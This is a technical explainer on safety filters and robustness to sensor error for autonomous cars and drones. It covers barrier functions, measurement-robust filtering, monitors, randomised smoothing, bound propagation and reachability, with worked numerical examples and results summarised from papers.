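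A simple smoother moves its estimate by a share K of the difference between the new reading and the old estimate. If each reading has an independent error of 0.5 m, a gain K of 0.5 reduces the typical error to 0.29 m, and a gain of 0.2 reduces it to 0.17 m. But the estimate lags behind the true gap, which shrinks by 1.5 m every 0.1 seconds in the running example. At ten readings a second, the smoothed gap is too long by

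1.5 × (1 − K)/K metres

The lag is 1.5 m for a gain of 0.5 and 6 m for a gain of 0.2, far more than the noise the smoothing removes. For a stationary obstacle, a tracker can avoid the lag by subtracting the distance the car has travelled since the last reading. It cannot avoid the lag for a change it doesn't predict, such as a pedestrian stepping out.

| Processing step, at ten frames a second | Delay | Distance travelled at 15 m/s |
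|---|---|---|
| Image-cleaning program that runs for 30 ms | 0.03 s | 0.45 m |
| Median of the last three readings | 0.1 s | 1.5 m |
| Smoothing with a gain of 0.5, without motion correction | 0.1 s | 1.5 m |
| Waiting for three detections in a row | 0.2 s | 3 m |
| Smoothing with a gain of 0.2, without motion correction | 0.4 s | 6 m |

A car that first detects the obstacle at 30 m has 8.44 m to spare, so the last two steps together would make it crash. The median suits brief faults better because a single false reading never reaches the model and a real change arrives only one frame late.

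Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors. *Risk Aware Safe Control with Multi-Modal Sensing for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) fuses a pedestrian's position from lidar, a camera and V2X (radio messages between vehicles and their surroundings). The method amounts to a weighted average, with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 respectively. In the paper's simulations, the three sources have typical errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0 m. If these errors are independent, the weighted average has a typical error of 0.22 m, worse than the lidar alone.

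Weighting each source by its precision would reduce the error to 0.09 m, but it would give the lidar a weight of 0.79, so a lidar fault of 0.5 m would move the fused position by 0.40 m instead of 0.20 m. Developers therefore have to choose between accuracy in normal conditions and resistance to a fault in the most precise sensor. Old messages also cause errors, because a pedestrian moving at 4.5 m/s, the speed in these simulations, covers a metre in 0.22 seconds.

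Input cleaning removes a known disturbance, such as glare in an image or odd characters in a text prompt. It can also remove evidence, such as the faint outline of a pedestrian in dark clothes at night.

### How a safety filter works

Many safety filters use a control barrier function, a formula h that is positive while the car is safe and zero at the edge of safety. In the running example, h can be the room left over after the half-second delay and a full stop:

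h = d − vt − v²/(2b)

At a gap of 30 m and a speed of 15 m/s, h is 8.44 m. The filter then works in three steps:

1. It calculates how fast h would fall if the car carried out the policy's command.
2. It compares this rate with a limit of αh, where the developer chooses α. The less room the car has left, the more slowly it may use it up.
3. If the command exceeds the limit, the filter replaces it with the closest command that does not.

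For the stationary obstacle, the limit requires braking of at least

a = b(1 − αh/v)

With α = 1 per second, the filter does not intervene for a car at 15 m/s until the gap shrinks to 36.56 m. At the same speed, it requires braking at 3.5 m/s² when the gap is 30 m and at the full 8 m/s² when it is 21.56 m. If the car and the road behave as the formula assumes, h shrinks more and more slowly and never drops below zero.

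The gap alone could not serve as h because, as *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control* (2023) explains, the command must directly affect how fast h changes. Braking affects the gap only through the speed, so h has to include the speed. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrated such filters on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

While a filter is intervening, the braking it requires changes by bα/v for each metre of change in the gap, which is 0.53 m/s² for α = 1 and 1.07 m/s² for α = 2. A larger α lets the car drive closer before the filter intervenes, but it also makes the filter respond more sharply to a measurement error. *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) also criticises standard filters for switching between the original and the corrected command, and for assuming that the car perceives everything around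 it.

### Allowing for measurement error

If the measured gap is too long, an ordinary filter can approve a command that leads to a crash. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a margin to the rule:

rate of change of h + αh ≥ ε(L₁ + L₂|a|)

The filter calculates the left side from the measured state. The right side is the most that a measurement error of size ε could inflate the left side. L₁ and L₂ are Lipschitz constants, and L₂ multiplies the size of the command because an error also makes the command's effect uncertain.

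In the running example, suppose the measured gap can be wrong by up to 1 m. The true h can then be 1 m smaller than the calculated h, so the last braking point moves from 21.56 m to 22.56 m. An additional speed error of up to 0.5 m/s moves it to about 23.8 m.

Dean and colleagues prove that the true state stays safe if the error never exceeds ε and a command that satisfies the rule always exists. Neither condition is certain to hold. If errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the measured gap is more than 1 m too long in 2.3% of readings. And if ε is large, no command may satisfy the rule. Engineers then often let the filter break the rule at a penalty, but the guarantee no longer applies.

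*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compared several filters on a simulated four-rotor drone. The drone had to fly to a goal behind an obstacle with a radius of 0.25 m, and each setting had 1,000 runs.

| Filter | Collisions, error up to 0.1 m | Collisions, error up to 0.3 m | Goal not reached in time, error up to 0.3 m | Computing time per step |
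|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier function | 0.1% | 17.7% | 0% | 0.47 ms |
| Fixed extra margin (R-CBF 1.0) | 0% | 3.8% | 0% | 0.59 ms |
| Adjusted extra margin (R-CBF-QP) | 0% | 15.7% | 0% | 0.54 ms |
| Safe for every possible position (Duality CBF) | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 45.28 ms |
| DMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.27 ms |
| NMR-CBF | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.57 ms |

Duality CBF searches for one command that is safe for every position the drone could be in. This prevents collisions, but the drone can hesitate when some of those positions require passing on the left and others on the right. DMR-CBF, one of the two new filters, assumes the worst case for how the danger develops by itself but calculates the command's effect from the measured position. NMR-CBF replaces the worst-case search with a neural network and has no guarantee. After 1,000 runs without a collision, its true collision rate could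 still be 0.3%.

Rober and colleagues also tested a four-legged robot whose position estimate drifted. It avoided the obstacles in all ten runs with NMR-CBF and in seven of ten with a standard filter. If the two filters were equally good, chance alone would put all three collisions in the standard filter's runs about one time in ten.

For cars, Chang and colleagues combined their sensor fusion with a filter that samples many possible positions for the car and the pedestrian. The filter calculates the barrier rule for each sample and requires the average of the worst few percent to satisfy the rule. The table shows how many of 100 simulated runs avoided the pedestrian. The plain filter uses an unweighted average of the three sensors.

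| Errors | Plain filter | Weighted fusion | Weighted fusion and worst-case average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS error 0.1 m | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| GPS error 0.5 m | 67 | 75 | 97 |
| GPS error 0.5 m, radio positions offset by 1 m | 92 | 90 | 100 |

The worst-case average accounts for most of the improvement. Weighted fusion alone did worse with accurate GPS, and its gain from 67 to 75 could be due to chance. Surprisingly, the plain filter did much better when the radio positions were also wrong. The offset probably shifted the pedestrian's estimated position in a direction that made the car keep its distance, so an offset in the other direction could have the opposite effect.

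Chang and colleagues also ran the complete system on a full-size car, which avoided a moving obstacle, but they report success rates only for the simulations. They exclude obstacles that appear suddenly at close range, where there may be no command that satisfies the rule.

### Correcting the observation instead of the command

Another way to allow for measurement error is to give the policy a pessimistic version of the observation and let it choose the action. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) compares this with command filtering for small delivery drones with unreliable satellite positioning. In each simulated run, about 65 drones fly along crossing and merging routes. Every second, a learned policy commands each drone to slow down, hold its speed or speed up. The drones should stay at least 100 m apart. An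 adversary shifts the reported positions by up to 60 m in each direction, and the speeds by up to 2 m/s, to make dangerous encounters look safe.

Both methods first calculate the most dangerous traffic situation that fits the reports. The command filter checks the three possible commands against a barrier function and selects the permitted one closest to the policy's choice. The observation filter gives the policy the dangerous situation as input and uses the resulting command. Averaged over all levels of interference, observation filtering reduced violations of the 100 m limit from 0.24 to 0.02 per run, while command filtering made hardly any difference.

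Zongo and Wei suggest that the barrier function disrupted the policy's manoeuvres because it looks only one second ahead, while the policy had learned sequences of speed changes. They also note that the filter could choose from only three coarse commands. The result therefore doesn't show that command filters are ineffective in general. Chang and colleagues tested one that could adjust braking and steering continuously, and it worked well.

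Observation filtering may also do harm. With accurate positioning, violations rose from 0.02 to 0.08 per run with the filter, or from two to eight over 100 runs. This could be due to chance, but needless slowing could plausibly create new conflicts. The filter also gave little protection against strong interference when it assumed only a tenth of the maximum error. Observation filtering offers no proof of safety, because the outcome depends on how the policy reacts.

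For a car, observation filtering could mean subtracting 1 m from every measured gap, which works only if the policy reacts to the gap. Several driving models hardly changed their plans when testers inserted a pedestrian into the lane. Showing these models the pedestrian a metre closer would not help, so the filter has to act on the commands they output.

### Decisions with memory

A switching rule with hysteresis keeps its current choice until the evidence has clearly reversed. This stops measurement noise from making a car alternate between passing an obstacle on the left and on the right.

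Suppose the car is heading for the middle of the obstacle and its measured sideways position has an error of 0.2 m. A rule that chooses a side again in each frame would change sides about five times a second. If the rule changes sides only when the reading is at least 0.6 m past the middle, it does so in about one frame in 740. Over the 2.7 seconds it takes to cover 40 m, the probability that it changes sides at all is about 4%.

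The drawback is that the car sometimes passes on the farther side. At 40 m, a car that is 0.6 m off the middle needs a sideways acceleration of 1.2 m/s² for the farther side and 0.7 m/s² for the nearer one. At 22 m, the farther side would take 6.2 m/s², more than the 5 m/s² that Kaul and colleagues assume a car can manage. The rule therefore has to select a side early, and drop that choice at once if another vehicle blocks that side.

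Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas (2019), in *A Hybrid Controller for Obstacle Avoidance in an n-dimensional Euclidean Space*, prove that such a rule can keep a controller from switching back and forth endlessly. Their controller has one mode for heading to the goal and two for going around a spherical obstacle. It starts going around when the vehicle is inside a thin shell around the obstacle and the direct route would bring it closer. It returns to the direct route only after the vehicle has left a larger region, so the vehicle must cross the space between the two boundaries before the controller can switch back.

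The proof guarantees that a vehicle starting anywhere outside the obstacle never enters it and reaches its goal. No continuous rule without memory can guarantee both. *Obstacle Avoidance via Hybrid Feedback* (Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas, 2021) extends the method to several ellipsoidal obstacles. It also notes that arbitrarily small disturbances can trap a vehicle away from its goal if its controller is continuous.

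Both papers model the vehicle as a point that can change its velocity instantly and is given the obstacles' positions. A car travelling at 15 m/s cannot change its velocity instantly, and its estimates of obstacle positions are uncertain. The proofs therefore support the switching principle but do not guarantee that a car using it is safe.

### Monitors and fallback

A monitor estimates whether the model is currently reliable and makes the car drive more cautiously if it is not. Possible triggers for more cautious driving are conflicting sensor readings, images unlike the training data, a warning from a detector such as AD², or a written explanation that changes although the scene has not.

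*Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (Borquez and Fisac, 2026) uses a monitor to adjust a safety filter on a simulated racing car. The monitor is a network trained to compress and reconstruct the policy's usual lidar scans, so a poor reconstruction indicates an unfamiliar scene. The filter lets the car use up 55% of its remaining safety margin in one step at full confidence, but only 8% at zero confidence. The policy was trained on gentle left-hand bends and tested on tracks with sharp corners in both directions.

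| Filter setting | Crashes in 60 laps, normal grip | Lap time | Crashes in 60 laps, low grip | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | none completed |
| Always 8% | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Always 55% | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Adjusted by the monitor | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

In the low-grip test, the filter still assumed normal grip. In the running example, the same proportional loss of grip would reduce the maximum braking from 8 to 4.6 m/s² and raise the limit distance from 21.56 m to about 32 m. A filter that first braked at 21.56 m would start braking more than 10 m too late.

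The monitor could not detect the loss of grip either. It became cautious at the sharp corners because their shape was unfamiliar, and grip happened to matter most there. On an icy road with a familiar shape, it would probably stay confident. The gain was also small, since the always-cautious filter had no crashes and was only half a second slower per lap on the slippery track.

The right response to an alarm depends on how many alarms are false. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs once in 100 hours of driving, and the monitor catches 95% of these faults but also raises one false alarm an hour. Fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real. Making an emergency stop at every alarm would endanger the traffic behind. In the earlier example, a driver following 15 m behind hit the braking car at about 11 m/s.

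Slowing from 15 to 12 m/s at 2 m/s² is much safer. It shortens the limit distance from 21.56 m to 15 m, and a driver 15 m behind who reacts after 1.5 seconds and slows equally gently is still 10.5 m behind afterward. A car can therefore slow down at the first alarm and stop only if the alarm persists or another sensor confirms it. But at 12 m/s, the car travels another 1.2 m for every 0.1 seconds it waits. Stopping in a live lane is also dangerous, so the fallback should include a way to reach the hard shoulder or another safe place.

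### Proving that an output changes little

Tests can find harmful perturbations, but ruling them out requires a proof. Randomised smoothing provides such a proof without examining the network's structure. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each, and uses the average output or the most frequent choice.

For a risk score between 0 and 1, the slope of the exact average cannot exceed 0.399/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the added noise. Sensor noise of the same size set the same limit on a correct risk estimate in the running example. Adding 0.5 m of noise to the measured gap thus limits the change over 10 cm to 0.08, which rules out a jump from 0.10 to 0.70 at 40 m. However, the added noise and the sensor's own noise combine to 0.71 m, which lowers the steepest slope of a correct predictor from 0.8 to 0.56 per metre.

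For a choice such as "brake", suppose the model makes it in a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. The most frequent choice then stays the same for every change to the input with a Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) below

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ used for the crash probability. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, this length is 0.58. In an image with 500,000 values, changing every value by 8/255 has a length of 22. If all the values change equally, the guarantee covers only about a fifth of one brightness step.

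Randomised smoothing uses only a network's outputs, so it works for networks of any size, but it requires many runs. If 300 runs all give the same choice, one can be 95% confident that p is at least 0.99. At the 99 milliseconds per run that NVIDIA measured for Alpamayo-R1, running them one after another would take about 30 seconds. The guarantee also applies only around the input that the program sampled, so the program has to repeat the calculation for each new image.

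Bound propagation calculates limits for every unit in the network, layer by layer, starting from the lowest and highest possible value of each input. The resulting output limits are guaranteed for every perturbation within the input limits, but they can be too wide to be useful. Suppose one unit outputs 2x, another outputs x, and a unit in the next layer subtracts x from 2x. For x between 0 and 1, the result lies between 0 and 1. Interval arithmetic treats the two outputs as independent, so it gives −1 to 2. Tools such as CROWN reduce this problem by expressing the upper and lower limits as linear functions of the inputs.

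*GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) used bound propagation while a simulated aircraft taxied along a runway. A network estimated the aircraft's position from images of only 8 by 16 pixels, and an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.021. Calculating the limits and a safe command took 0.032 seconds per step, in which time a car at 15 m/s travels about half a metre. A dashcam frame of 1280 by 720 pixels has about 20,000 times as many values, so this result is little evidence of how fast the method would run on end-to-end driving models.

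### Proving that the car does not crash

A proof that the output changes little does not show that the car is safe, since a policy that never brakes has a perfectly stable output. A policy that switches from no braking to full braking at a measured gap of 25 m has no finite Lipschitz constant, yet it can be safe. If the measured gap is wrong by at most 1 m and the policy runs ten times a second, it commands full braking at a true gap of at least 22.5 m, and the car stops.

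Reachability analysis proves safety by working backwards from a crash. It finds all the states from which the car can still avoid one, even if every disturbance is as harmful as possible. In the running example, the limit distance already gives the answer. For more complicated motion, a program divides the possible states into a grid and repeatedly calculates

V(x) = min(c(x), max over commands of min over disturbances of V(next state))

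Here c(x) is the present distance from danger, and V is the smallest distance that the car can guarantee from then on. If V is at least zero, the car can stay safe. The grid grows very quickly as quantities are added. With 100 values for each quantity, three quantities give a million cells and six give a trillion. GUARDIAN's aircraft is described by three quantities. Rober, Jia and How left GUARDIAN out of their four-rotor drone test because that drone has 12.

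GUARDIAN uses both kinds of proof. Bound propagation gives the range of positions the aircraft could be in, and the filter takes over if the planned command would be unsafe from any of them. The proof requires that pushing the command in one direction improves safety for every position near the edge of the safe region. An obstacle that the vehicle can pass on either side breaks this condition. When Rober, Jia and How tested GUARDIAN with such an obstacle and a simpler simulated vehicle, the filter caused collisions and the vehicle often failed to reach the goal.

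A similar proof for a car would have to set limits on the changes to the image, the resulting error in the estimated gap, and the car's movement. It would also depend on assumptions about the brakes and the road. Limits on the error in the estimated distance are useless if the network fails to detect the obstacle.

### How unreliable a sensor may become

The proofs above start with a known limit on the error. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) start instead with the lowest acceptable value (expected total reward) of a policy, and calculate how far the sensor can deviate from its expected behaviour before the value falls below that minimum.

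The sensor model gives the probability of each observation in each state, and each probability can change by up to δ. Increasing δ never raises the worst-case value, so a program can use binary search to find the largest δ for which that value is still acceptable.

In one version of the problem, the deviation depends only on the state and the action. In another, it can also depend on what has happened before, which is more pessimistic but easier to calculate. The history-dependent version took about 31 minutes for a test problem with 16,385 states, while the first version took about three and a half hours for 6,273 states.

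One case study compares two policies for inspecting manufactured parts. One is designed for a machine that is 99% accurate, and the other for a machine that is about 90% accurate. Both accept about one faulty part in 100 under normal conditions, but the second tolerates much larger measurement errors.

Two other case studies concern a rover choosing a route, but none of the case studies involves road traffic. The method needs a finite list of states and observations and a policy with finite memory, so it cannot handle a camera-based network directly. An engineer could, however, apply it to a simplified model of detection and braking.

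In the running example, suppose that from 30 m the system has a 90% chance of detecting the obstacle in each frame, and six frames in which to detect it in time. If the car brakes at the first detection and the misses are independent, the probability of a crash is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If one in 10,000 is acceptable, the detection probability can fall to 78.5%, so δ is 0.115. A policy that waits for two detections in a row, to avoid false alarms, crashes in about 0.4% of cases even with the normal sensor. If the misses come in blocks, as they do with flashing emergency lights, both policies tolerate less.
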